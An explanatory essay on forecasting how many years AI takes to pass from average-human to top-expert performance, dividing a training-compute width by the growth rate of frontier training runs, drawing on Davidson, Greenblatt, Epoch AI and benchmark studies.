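# How many years AI takes to pass from average human to top expert, estimated from training compute

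## The calculation and the quantities it needs

Crossing time is the number of calendar years AI takes to pass from the performance of an average human to that of the best human experts. Forecasters who reason from computing power estimate it by dividing the gap in training computation between an average-level AI and an expert-level one by the rate at which developers enlarge their training runs. Most of the difficulty lies in choosing these two numbers. The method comes from Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), a study for the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving.

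The crossing time matters because it determines how long the world has AI of ordinary human ability before it has AI better than any expert. Davidson's full *Takeoff speeds report* says a short interval would leave less warning of danger and less time for safety research on systems that resemble the more dangerous ones to come. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a similar interval, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The crossing time is also relevant to an old claim that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein is tiny.

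### Training compute

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (its parameters, or weights) that turn an input, such as a passage of text, into an output, such as a guess at the next word. To train it, the developer's computers run an example through the network, measure the error, adjust the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, then repeat with the next example. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations).

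According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, "compute" can also mean the speed of a processor, in operations per second, or the chips themselves. Here it always means the total number of operations.

For a language model, the total depends on the size of the network and the amount of text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule. Running one token (a word or piece of a word) through the network takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to correct the weights takes about four more, so training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in May 2020, has 175 billion parameters. *Training compute of frontier AI models*, from the nonprofit research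 institute Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, puts its training at 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which implies a little under 300 billion tokens of text.

More compute has meant better models, and with some regularity. Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes, from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05:

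loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Increasing compute tenfold multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89. This reduces the loss by about 11%, whether the model starts small or large.

Loss measures skill only indirectly, so test results matter more for a forecast about experts. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 language models released between 2022 and early 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. They found that ten times the compute raises the log-odds of a correct answer by 0.79. A model that gets half the questions right would therefore get about 69% right with ten times the compute, and about 83% with a hundred times. Among the best models, compute accounted for 80 to 90% of the level of performance. Across all 809, it explained only about a third of the variation, because developers differ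 considerably in how efficiently they use their chips. The case for forecasting from compute is therefore strongest for frontier models, which are the ones the forecast covers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these scaling relationships as regularities that may break down outside the range researchers have observed. It also notes that since January 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training (refining a model after its main training run) and from letting models compute for longer when they answer. Counting only training compute leaves out the gains from this longer computation, which tends to make the estimated crossing time too high.

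### Orders of magnitude

Since each tenfold increase brings a roughly similar improvement, forecasters count in tenfold steps, called orders of magnitude (OOMs). Two OOMs are a factor of 100, three are 1,000, and half an OOM is about 3.2. The number of OOMs between two amounts is the base-10 logarithm of the larger divided by the smaller.

For example, Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67 times as much as GPT-3, or 1.8 orders of magnitude (OOMs) more. OpenAI released the two models 2.8 years apart, so the compute used in its largest training runs grew by about 0.65 OOMs a year over that period, or roughly 4.5 times a year. Grok 4 had the largest known training run in Epoch AI's summary of its findings, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 1.4 OOMs more than GPT-4.

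The same logarithm converts any yearly growth factor to OOMs a year. Growth of 4 times a year is 0.60 OOMs a year, and growth of 5 times a year is 0.70. The recent trend at the frontier lies between these two rates. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* dashboard, last updated in November 2026, gives the higher rate and the equivalent doubling time, 5.2 months.

### Dividing the width by the growth rate

The *human range* here is the span of performance from an average human to a top expert. Other writers use different endpoints. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020), for instance, measures from a human beginner to superhuman play, which took computers more than 30 years.

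Two quantities then go into the forecast. The *compute width*, W, is the number of OOMs of training compute that take an AI across the human range if its algorithms stay the same. The *frontier growth rate*, g, is the speed at which the compute of the largest training runs grows, in OOMs per year. The crossing time T is one divided by the other:

T = W / g

If an expert-level AI needs 100 times the training compute of an average-level one, then W = 2. With g = 0.65, midway between the two rates above, T = 2 / 0.65, or about 3.1 years. Compounding year by year gives the same answer. At 0.65 OOMs a year, compute grows to about 4.5 times its starting level after one year, 20 times after two and 89 times after three, and it reaches 100 times about a month later.

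The result is more sensitive to the width than to g. Moving g from 0.60 to 0.70 only shortens the crossing from 3.3 years to 2.9, while one more OOM of width adds a year and a half. A width of 2 OOMs is only slightly more than the distance from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

Davidson built the calculation for a different pair of endpoints. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could perform all of them. He calls this distance the effective FLOP gap and measures it in *effective compute*, which is physical compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. (He gives the example that a FLOP spent with 2025 methods may be worth ten spent with 2020 methods.) His best guess for the gap is 4 OOMs. Dividing by an average speed of 0.5 OOMs a year gives 8 years, before he allows for AI speeding up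 its own development. T = W / g keeps this structure but changes the endpoints to average human and top expert. His 4 OOMs cannot simply serve as W, because an AI that can perform a fifth of the economy's cognitive work need not be at the level of an average human in any particular domain.

The speed in Davidson's version is a sum. The effective compute of the largest training run equals the money spent on it, times the FLOP that each dollar buys, times the efficiency of the algorithms. When quantities multiply, their growth rates add, which gives:

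years = effective FLOP gap / (growth in spending + growth in FLOP per dollar + growth in algorithmic efficiency)

Growth in spending and growth in FLOP per dollar together determine g, the growth rate of training compute. Epoch AI's dashboard allows a rough check. Training costs have been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, or 0.54 OOMs, and the performance that a dollar of AI chips buys has been growing by a factor of 1.49 a year, or 0.17 OOMs. These add up to about 0.7 OOMs a year, in line with the growth in training compute that Epoch AI measures directly, though the figures cover somewhat different periods, so the closeness of the match is partly luck.

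Davidson's percentages are instantaneous growth rates, which compound continuously. In the worked example of the *Takeoff speeds report*, the gap is 6 OOMs, spending grows at 30%, FLOP per dollar at 40% and algorithms at 40%. The total is 110%, which means growth by a factor of e^1.1, or 3.0, each year, and he concludes that the crossing takes 13 years. A reader who mistakes 110% for ordinary annual growth, a factor of 2.1 each year, will get nearly 19 years instead.

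Davidson has good reason to use instantaneous rates, because the rates of multiplied quantities add exactly. Ordinary annual percentages do not, so annual growth of 30%, 40% and 40% compounds to 155% rather than 110%. The two conventions nearly agree below about 10% a year, but training compute grows far faster than that. OOMs per year also add exactly, and nobody can mistake them for annual percentages. Dividing an instantaneous rate by 2.303, the natural logarithm of 10, converts it to OOMs per year. Davidson's 110% becomes 0.48 OOMs a year, and 6 / 0.48 gives his 13 years after rounding.

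| Growth in one year | OOMs per year | Doubling time | Instantaneous rate | Years to cross 2 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 times | 0.32 | 11.2 months | 74% | 6.2 |
| 3.0 times | 0.48 | 7.6 months | 110% | 4.2 |
| 4 times | 0.60 | 6.0 months | 139% | 3.3 |
| 4.5 times | 0.65 | 5.5 months | 150% | 3.1 |
| 5 times | 0.70 | 5.2 months | 161% | 2.9 |

### What the formula takes for granted

The answer of 3.1 years depends on five simplifications: one width, a constant growth rate, a single task, fixed algorithms and instant observation. The following steps relax them in turn.

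The formula uses a single value for W, but nobody knows W that precisely. Davidson considers anything from about 1 to 8 OOMs plausible for his own gap. At his average speed of 0.5 OOMs a year, crossing that gap would take about 2 to 16 years.

The growth rate, too, may change during the crossing. In Davidson's simplest model it starts at about 0.7 OOMs a year and falls to about 0.4, once developers can no longer raise the share of the world's AI chips that goes into the largest run. It could also jump, if a developer suddenly decided to spend much more, or climb, if AI took over part of AI research. With a changing rate, T is the time at which the growth accumulated since the start of the crossing adds up to W:

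∫₀ᵀ g(t) dt = W

Dividing W by g still works if g is the average rate over the crossing, but that average depends on how long the crossing lasts and when it begins.

Each pair of W and g describes one skill. The *Takeoff speeds report* points out that a calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers, which a person with an IQ of 45 cannot do in their head. AI enters and leaves the human range at different dates for different skills, so even if it crosses the range in three years for each skill, the wait between the first skill and the last could be much longer.

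Algorithms also improve. Mertens and colleagues estimate that between early 2023 and late 2024, improvements in methods shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given exam score by a factor of 7.5, or nearly 0.9 OOMs. Ignoring such gains makes the estimated crossing time too long. But if W was estimated by comparing older models with newer ones, it already includes some of the improvement, and adding the full gains would count that part twice, which can make the estimate too short.

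The formula dates a crossing by when training runs reach the required size. The public learns of a capability only after a developer has released the model and someone has tested it against people, and use can come later still. Medical systems that match human diagnosis in research settings often need another three to five years before hospitals adopt them widely, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. An equal delay at both ends of the human range would move the whole crossing later without changing its length, but unequal delays would change the length too. With a delay of half a year at the bottom and two years at the top, an observer would see a crossing of 4.6 years instead of 3.1. Davidson also considers the opposite case, in which weaker systems face longer delays than stronger ones and the crossing looks faster from outside than it was in the laboratory. On balance,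 he expects AI's effects on the world to build up more slowly than its capabilities, though he allows that most of these effects might arrive suddenly once AI is superhuman.

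## Choosing a compute width and its endpoints

The compute width W is hard to measure directly. A developer would have to train a whole series of models by one method and test each of them against people of every standard. Forecasters estimate it from two other quantities. They pick a scale of skill on which both people and AIs have scores, take the distance D on that scale between an average human and a top expert, and divide it by s, the skill that each tenfold increase in training compute adds:

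W = D / s

The estimates below range from about half an OOM to about ten. Researchers disagree about s, but much of the spread arises because they put different people at the two ends of D.

### Elo ratings in Go

The board game Go suits this method because people and programs share one rating scale. In the Elo system, a player who is d points ahead wins with odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, so a 400-point lead gives odds of 10 to 1.

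Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts the world's best Go player at 3,800 Elo and an intermediate amateur about 2,800 points lower, a gap at which the amateur could expect to win one game in ten million. He estimated s from the published training curves of AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Each doubling of its training compute added roughly 300 to 700 points, so crossing the range takes between 2,800 / 700 = 4 and 2,800 / 300 = 9.3 doublings. A doubling is 0.30 OOMs, so W is between 1.2 and 2.8 OOMs, which he rounds to 1 to 3.

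This division only works if a doubling adds about as many points at the bottom of the range as at the top. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) cites experiments in Hex, Pentago and Connect Four that support this, because Elo rose in a roughly straight line against the logarithm of training compute. These games are simpler than Go, so the experiments are better evidence for the straight-line relationship than for the figure of 300 to 700 points.

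Davidson's own question was about economic value, so he also tried a higher starting point, where people can earn money by playing. Professional ratings start at about 2,700 Elo, and he chose a slightly lower 2,400. The remaining 1,400 points take 2 to 4.7 doublings, or about 0.5 to 1.5 OOMs. Raising the starting point halves W, even though the program and its training are the same.

Davidson trusts his evidence from Go more than his impressions of successive GPT models, because Go ratings compare the program with actual human players. But Go is only one game, and he expects the gap across all cognitive tasks to be wider.

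### Standard deviations on exams and contests

Most skills have no Elo rating, but many have an exam or a contest that ranks people. For those skills, the natural unit is the standard deviation (SD), which measures how much people's scores vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, someone 1 SD above the average beats 84% of people, and someone 2 SDs above beats 98%.

The most detailed estimate in these units comes from *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), an essay by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research. He guesses that ten times the effective compute moves an AI up by about 1.2 SDs within a profession. In a profession of 2 million people, the best is about 5 SDs above the median, so the width from median to best is 5 / 1.2, or about 4.2 OOMs.

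He got the 1.2 mainly by comparing OpenAI's GPT-3.5 with GPT-4 on exams that people also take. He converted each model's percentile into SDs from the human average and took the difference. GPT-4 was ahead by 1.2 SDs on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, by 0.5 on the SAT, by 1.0 and 1.4 on the quantitative and verbal parts of the GRE, and by 1.9 on AP calculus. Its average lead was 1.2 SDs. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 1 to 1.5 OOMs more effective compute than GPT-3.5, which gives 0.8 to 1.2 SDs per OOM. At 1 SD per OOM, the width would be 5 OOMs.

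OpenAI's later reasoning models support the same conclusion. From o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3, scores rose by about 1 SD on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, and on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times the compute of o1, and Greenblatt thinks a similar increase from o1-preview to o1 is plausible. But he is counting the compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the developer rewards correct answers. If this stage was a small part of training, a tenfold increase in its compute raised total training compute by far less than tenfold, and the width in total training compute would be smaller than the comparison suggests.

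The 1.2 is uncertain for other reasons too, and Greenblatt himself gives it "huge error bars". His tenfold increase also provides three times as many copies of the AI, each running 1.25 times as fast, so a developer who wanted only skill might get somewhat more of it. His estimate is for the period after AI has automated AI research, but the exam evidence comes from much weaker models. The exam SDs also describe everyone who takes the exam, while he applies them to members of a profession. If professionals differ less than exam candidates do, an SD on the exam is a larger difference in skill than an SD within the profession, and W would be smaller.

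He also doubts that SDs fit the top of the range. He offers an alternative rule based on rank, in which each OOM improves an AI's rank in its profession 20-fold, say from 1,000th to 50th. He means this for people already in about the top quarter. The table applies both rules to a profession of 2 million, starting from the median.

| SDs above the median | Rank | OOMs at 1.2 SDs per OOM | OOMs at 20 times the rank per OOM |
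|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 50,000 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 63 | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1 | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The totals nearly agree, but the rules divide the crossing differently. Going from 63rd to best takes 0.8 OOMs under the SD rule and 1.4 under the rank rule. Greenblatt expects the rank rule to be more accurate around the best humans, because the SD rule implies faster progress there than he believes AI has made historically, but he prefers SDs above the human range. If he is right about the rank rule, an AI would spend more of the crossing among people who are already very good, and less among ordinary practitioners, than a steady 1.2 SDs per OOM implies.

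AlphaGo Zero gives a much higher figure for s. In one training run, it rose from about 2,400 Elo at hour 15, roughly the level of the 1,000th best player, to about 4,000 at hour 40, somewhat above the best player's level. Greenblatt counts this as 1.9 SDs for a little less than three times the compute, or about 4 SDs per OOM, and allows a range of 2 to 4. The width for 5 SDs would then be only 1.3 to 2.5 OOMs, close to what Davidson found from the same program.

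Greenblatt gives several reasons to discount this. Progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, partly because developers lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) as training goes on. The final AlphaGo Zero, a larger network, seems to have needed more compute to reach the same two ratings. The Elo figures support his caution, since a gain of 1,600 points in 1.4 doublings is over 1,100 per doubling, well above the 300 to 700 that Davidson took from the same paper.

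### Brain size

If all people learn by roughly the same algorithm, the relation between brain size and test scores among people gives some indication of how much a neural network would gain from being larger without changing its algorithm.

Davidson concluded from studies of brain volume that a 10% larger brain might go with 4.5 more IQ points. A tenfold increase in size takes about 24 successive increases of 10%, which would add about 110 points. He then assumed that a ten times larger AI model should also have ten times the training data, as the usual "Chinchilla" rule for language models recommends. Training compute grows with the product of the two, so it rises 100-fold. On these assumptions, 2 OOMs of compute take a mind from IQ 45 to IQ 155, and 1 OOM covers the narrower range from IQ 70 to IQ 125.

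A toy model by a pseudonymous writer, tickybob (2025), in *How many OOMs of compute span the human range?*, begins with neurons. Counts of neurons in the human cortex have an SD of 10 to 17% of the average, and differences in brain volume account for some 5 to 15% of the variance in intelligence test scores. tickybob asks how much neuron counts would have to vary if they accounted for all of it. Taking the 5% figure, the SD would have to be √(1/0.05) = 4.47 times larger. Applied to the 17%, this gives an "effective" SD of 76%. Among 10 billion people, the most extreme should be about 6.5 SDs above average, so that person's effective neuron count, relative to the average, is:

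1 + 0.76 × 6.5 ≈ 6

An AI model with 6 times the parameters and 6 times the data needs 36 times the compute, or about 1.5 OOMs. With other values from tickybob's sources (an SD of 10% and a share of 15%), the same steps give 2.7 times the neurons and an even narrower range of 0.9 OOMs.

Greenblatt's brain-size figures give nearly the same width. He takes 1 SD of brain size to be a 12% difference in volume, worth about 0.3 SDs of IQ. A tenfold increase in size is then 20 SDs of brain size and 6 SDs of IQ. If compute rises in proportion to size, each OOM of compute adds 6 SDs of IQ, and 5 SDs take 0.8 OOMs. If data grows along with size, an OOM of compute increases size by only half an OOM, so s falls to 3 SDs per OOM and the width is 5 / 3, or 1.7 OOMs. Davidson's figures, converted to the same 5 SDs, give 1.4 OOMs.

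This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three writers start from nearly the same correlation between brain volume and test scores and rely on the same rule about data to reach these widths.

Readers of tickybob's post raised two objections. The first is that ability may not follow a normal distribution. If the things that make a brain work well, such as the number of synapses and the insulation of nerve fibres, multiply one another's effects instead of adding up, ability has a long upper tail and the best people are further from the average than a normal distribution implies. tickybob answered that test results look close to normal, but another reader replied that this is because test publishers rescale them to fit a normal distribution.

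If each SD multiplies the effective neuron count by 1.76 instead of adding 0.76 times the average, the most extreme person has 39 times the average count, and the width is 3.2 OOMs, twice tickybob's figure. The additive version gives nearly one person in ten a negative number of effective neurons, which is impossible.

The other objection is that a brain may not be comparable to a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. A network has the same number of artificial neurons before training, when it can do nothing useful, as it has afterward, so a count of neurons misses most of what makes it capable. People may differ mainly in how their neurons connect. Greenblatt adds that age and harmful mutations could shrink the brain and also impair it in other ways, in which case the correlation overstates the effect of size alone. People with larger brains also don't get more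 years of experience to learn from, whereas developers can give a larger model more data.

tickybob calls the comparison with transformers "probably wrong", and Greenblatt gives it little weight, though it does pull his best guess for s upwards. It is most useful as an argument that a narrow range is possible.

### Estimates from 2026

*Intelligence scales as the logarithm of compute and data* (2026), a LessWrong post, relates compute to IQ without reference to brains. It compares two S-shaped curves. AI's success rate on a typical benchmark rises from 10% to 90% as effective compute grows by about 1 OOM (the range is 0.5 to 2). People's success rate on a single IQ-test question rises from 10% to 90% over about 50 IQ points. Matching the two curves gives 50 points per OOM, with a range of 25 to 100. People within 3 SDs of the average span 90 points, or a little under 2 OOMs. The 75 points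 between the median person and the best of 2 million correspond to 1.5 OOMs.

The author admits that one person's brain cannot do a hundred times more raw computation than another's, and suggests that people must differ in something like the efficiency of their algorithms or the quality of their training.

IQ tests given to AI models by the project TrackingAI provide a direct check, and they give a different answer. TrackingAI keeps some of its questions offline so that developers cannot train on them. Scores on those questions rose by only 15 to 20 points a year between early 2024 and mid-2026, while effective compute grew by roughly an OOM a year. At 15 to 20 points per OOM, a gain of 75 points takes 3.8 to 5 OOMs. The author thinks this rate is too low, because AI is far better at some kinds of question than at others, so its total score climbs more slowly than its success on any one kind.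 But the rate is close to Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs (18 IQ points), and his exam results are also whole-test scores. Much of the difference between a width of about 1.5 OOMs and one of 4 or 5 therefore depends on whether expert level refers to one kind of question or to the whole test.

Benchmark data offers another way to estimate the compute width. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. It also compares models within three of Meta's LLaMA families. Meta used the same algorithms and data sources at every size within a family, so the comparison isolates the effect of compute. A tenfold increase in training compute added about 0.39 units.

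*Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* (General-Purpose AI Policy Lab, 2026) placed people on a version of the same scale. It took human scores from published studies of technical and scientific benchmarks and fitted groups of people as if they were AI models. The resulting estimates were 0.55 for the average human, 1.54 for a skilled generalist (someone with an advanced education in another field), 2.54 for a domain expert and 4.53 for a top performer.

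Together, the two give a width of about 5 OOMs (1.99 / 0.39) from average human to domain expert, and about 10 OOMs from average human to top performer.

The figure of 10 deserves very little weight because the top-performer level depends on two scores, one from the best player on a geography benchmark and one from a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The figure of 5 is somewhat better supported, although most groups have only two to four scores. The scales also differ slightly, and GPT-5 scores 2.81 on the version that includes people. Even so, 4.2 OOMs does not look like an extreme estimate with algorithms held fixed.

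### How the endpoints change the width

An "average human" could be a person with no training in the skill, or the median person who practises it. In board games and professions, these two differ widely in skill. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, the compute width to domain expert is 5 orders of magnitude from the average human, but 2.6 from the skilled generalist.

Tests of specialised knowledge may be too hard to measure an untrained person's ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions with four options each, skilled people from other fields scored 22%, while random guessing would score 25%. A test like this can show that they are below the experts but not how far below.

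The reverse happens on puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI. When the Policy Lab put such benchmarks back into its data, the average human rose above the domain expert, mainly because nobody had tested average people on the hard science questions or experts on the easy puzzles. The same group's *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) therefore uses four scales instead of one. In late August 2026, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge but below the experts at abstract puzzles. A compute width should therefore be defined for a specific skill as well as for specific groups of people.

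The answer also depends on the upper endpoint. Greenblatt supposes that the median employee at a leading AI company is about 1.5 SDs above the median of a 2-million-person field, and that the company's few best researchers are about 4.5 SDs above it. That gap is 3 SDs, or 2.5 OOMs at his rate. In contrast, tickybob goes from the median human to the most extreme of 10 billion, which is 6.5 SDs, or 5.4 OOMs at the same rate.

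Some studies report results for groups rather than individuals. *ForecastBench* (2024) asked 500 members of the public and 39 "superforecasters", people with a strong forecasting record, to estimate the probabilities of future events, and compared the groups' median answers. On the Brier score, where lower is better, the public got 0.121 and the superforecasters 0.096. Among language models, the score fell by about 0.028 per OOM of training compute, so the gap between the two human groups corresponds to only 0.9 OOMs.

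But the median of about 49 people's answers is usually better than one person's, so the lower endpoint is above an average individual, and the width for individuals is probably larger. The fit is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the compute needed to match the superforecasters covers almost 3 OOMs, more than three times the width.

A more basic criticism applies to any calculation of the form D / s. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI ability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Benchmarks can usually rank models but cannot show how much better one is than another, and Lewis sees a similar problem in tests of people. If Lewis is right, the rate of 1.2 SDs per OOM measured in the middle of the range may not hold near the top. Greenblatt has much the same worry about SDs.

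The criticism does not apply to W itself, which is a ratio between two amounts of compute. Measuring W directly would only require knowing which model matches the average human and which matches the expert, and a ranking by ability is enough for that. Forecasters need equal units only because they lack those two measurements and extrapolate from a rate.

### Why a width belongs to one algorithm

A better algorithm can make every level of skill cheaper without changing the distance between levels, or it can change the distance as well. The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to their data separates these effects. A model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

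C = k ln F + b

Here b stands for the general quality of the algorithm and k for how much capability grows with compute. Solving for F at the two ends of the human range and taking the ratio gives the width in OOMs:

W = (C_expert − C_average) / (2.303 k)

Because b cancels out, an improvement that raises only b lets AI reach both endpoints sooner without changing W, while one that raises k reduces W. Across the three LLaMA families, k ranged from 0.12 to 0.20, which gives a width of 7.2 to 4.3 OOMs from average human to domain expert. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the newest family, LLaMA 3.1, had the lowest k, and they lacked the data to test whether algorithmic progress usually changes k.

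They also fitted all their models together, old and new, which raised k to 0.22 and would cut the width to 3.9 OOMs. They warn that such a fit overstates k, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better algorithms, and the fit attributes the gains from both to compute. The *ForecastBench* trend also combines models from several developers, so it may have the same bias.

Another example is Go, where AlphaGo Zero searches through possible continuations before each move. Greenblatt thinks that without this search, its progress might have been closer to 1 SD per OOM than to 2 to 4. Covering the 5 SDs from the median player to the best would then take 5 OOMs instead of 1.3 to 2.5, even though the game and the human players are the same. A forecast that applies a width from past models to future ones assumes that they will turn compute into skill at about the same rate.

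### Three reference widths

No single width fits every skill, so the calculations that follow use three.

| Width | Increase in compute | Source | Endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 OOMs | 32 times | tickybob's brain-size model | Median human to the most extreme of 10 billion |
| 2 OOMs | 100 times | Middle of Davidson's range for Go | Intermediate amateur to world's best |
| 4.2 OOMs | 16,000 times | Greenblatt's 1.2 SDs per OOM | Median to best in a profession of 2 million |

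The 1.5-OOM width has the weakest support because it depends on treating brains like transformers, though matching IQ and benchmark curves happens to give the same number. The 2-OOM width has the best-measured endpoints but describes a single game. The 4.2-OOM width is the most relevant to professional work because it comes from AI models taking the same exams and contests as people. It is measured in effective compute, so better algorithms count towards crossing it along with larger training runs. At the growth rate of 0.65 OOMs a year used earlier, and with no improvement in algorithms, crossing the three widths would take 2.3, 3.1 and 6.5 years.

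## Choosing the growth rate of frontier training compute

The rate of 0.65 OOMs a year is the middle of Epoch AI's recommended range, growth of 4 to 5 times a year. Epoch AI's researchers reached that range in 2024 by fitting trends to several groups of models. Estimates varied by group, from about 4 times a year to more than 9, so a forecaster has to decide which training runs to count.

### How Epoch AI measured the trend

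The 2024 analysis used a database of 333 "notable" models released between 2010 and May 2024, up from 98 models in a study two years earlier. Epoch AI counts a model as notable if it has more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognised benchmark, or has historical importance or many users. The researchers fitted a straight line to the logarithm of training compute against release date and took its slope as the growth rate.

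Training compute for all notable models grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7 to 4.6. But most notable models are far smaller than the largest model of their day, and the crossing time depends on the largest. The researchers therefore made a separate fit for frontier models, defined as those among the ten largest by training compute when they came out. Compute for these models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year over the whole period. Any cutoff from 5 to 20 models gives a factor between 5.2 and 5.4.

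Frontier growth slowed around 2018, however, and averaged 4.2 times a year (3.6 to 4.9) from then until May 2024. One possible reason is that early experiments used much less hardware than researchers could have obtained, so researchers could scale up quickly until runs passed about 10²² FLOP and began to need large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. The 4.2 figure excludes two Go programs, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which spent most of their compute simulating games. Including them lowers the estimate to 3.3 times a year.

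Language models gave the highest estimate, 9.5 times a year from June 2017 to May 2024. This is a poor guide to the future because language models started well below the largest systems in other fields and spent the first few years catching up. Among the ten largest language models, growth slowed to 5.0 times a year (3.1 to 7.3) around mid-2020, close to the release of GPT-3. The largest models of individual companies grew at similar rates: 5.3 times a year at OpenAI, 4.9 at Google DeepMind and 7.1 at Meta, though all three estimates have wide intervals.

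Epoch AI recommends 4 to 5 times a year because most of these fits fall in or near that range. The range also matches what happened after GPT-3. Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP, growth of 4 to 5 times a year gives 1 × 10²⁵ to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and GPT-4's estimated compute is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. GPT-4 was part of the data behind the recommended range, though, which weakens this test. Using only models from before GPT-3, Epoch AI got 3.2 times a year for notable models and 6.9 for frontier models. Those rates would have put GPT-4 between 8 × 10²⁴ and 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a ninefold range.

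The estimate has changed little with later data. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times, or 0.60 to 0.78 OOMs a year. Its fit to 428 notable models, the latest from September 2025, gives 4.7 times a year (4.3 to 5.2).

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Training compute can grow because runs use more chips, last longer or use faster chips. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each of these for frontier models since 2018. The number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69 a year, the length of a run by 1.53 and the speed of a chip by 1.41. The product of these rates is 3.6, somewhat less than the 4.2 measured directly for training compute, because many models lack data on at least one of the three.

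On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for 33% and faster chips for 27%. Among the five largest models, more chips account for nearly half. Developers may also have learned to keep their chips busier, but only 22 models had data on this, so Epoch AI left it out.

More chips and longer runs account for almost three quarters of the growth, and both cost money. The frontier growth rate g therefore depends mainly on how much developers are willing to spend, which can change much faster than chip design. Runs are also hard to lengthen indefinitely, and Epoch AI thinks growth could slow after 2027 if they stop getting longer.

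### Estimating a run that the developer has not described

Leading developers often don't publish a model's size or the amount of data they trained it on, and the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token requires both numbers. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, describes two other methods.

One works from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

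Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice, typically 30 to 50% in large runs. For example, OpenAI said that training its 2020 image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by one Nvidia V100 chip. A V100 can perform 1.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and a day has 86,400 seconds. At 30% utilisation, the total is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

If even the hardware is unknown, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. It fits a curve relating score to compute for models whose compute it knows, then finds the point on the curve that matches the new model's score. A model with better algorithms scores higher for the same compute, so this method tends to overestimate how much compute it used. To limit the problem for leading models from 2024, Epoch AI compared them only with models whose algorithms were about as efficient as those of Meta's Llama 3, or more so.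 It also warns against using these estimates to study how scores depend on compute, because they already assume a relationship between the two. The warning applies to anyone who uses the database to estimate a compute width.

Epoch AI gives each training compute estimate a 90% confidence range of a factor of 3, 10 or 31 in either direction. GPT-4's estimate is in the least certain group because it is based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run.

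Errors of this size matter much more over short periods. If two runs are two years apart and the compute estimate for one of them is off by a factor of 3, g is off by 0.24 OOMs a year. True growth of 4.5 times a year would then appear as 7.8 or 2.6 times a year. Over six years, the same error shifts g by only 0.08 OOMs a year. An error that changes every model's estimate by the same factor has no effect on g.

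### The largest known runs in 2026

The largest training run with a published compute estimate is now that of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. *AI: Reset to Zero* (Parekh, 2026) reports a New York Times figure of almost 10²⁷ calculations. That is about twice the compute of the previous record holder, xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, says OpenAI has not disclosed the model's size. But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has described the model's training as the company's first run on more than 100,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest model*. That chip count allows a rough check of the New York Times figure. Nvidia's older H800 chip has a peak speed of just under 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 100,000 of them at 40% utilisation would need about 290 days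 to perform 10²⁷ operations. OpenAI used the faster Blackwell generation, so the figure is plausible for a run of several months.

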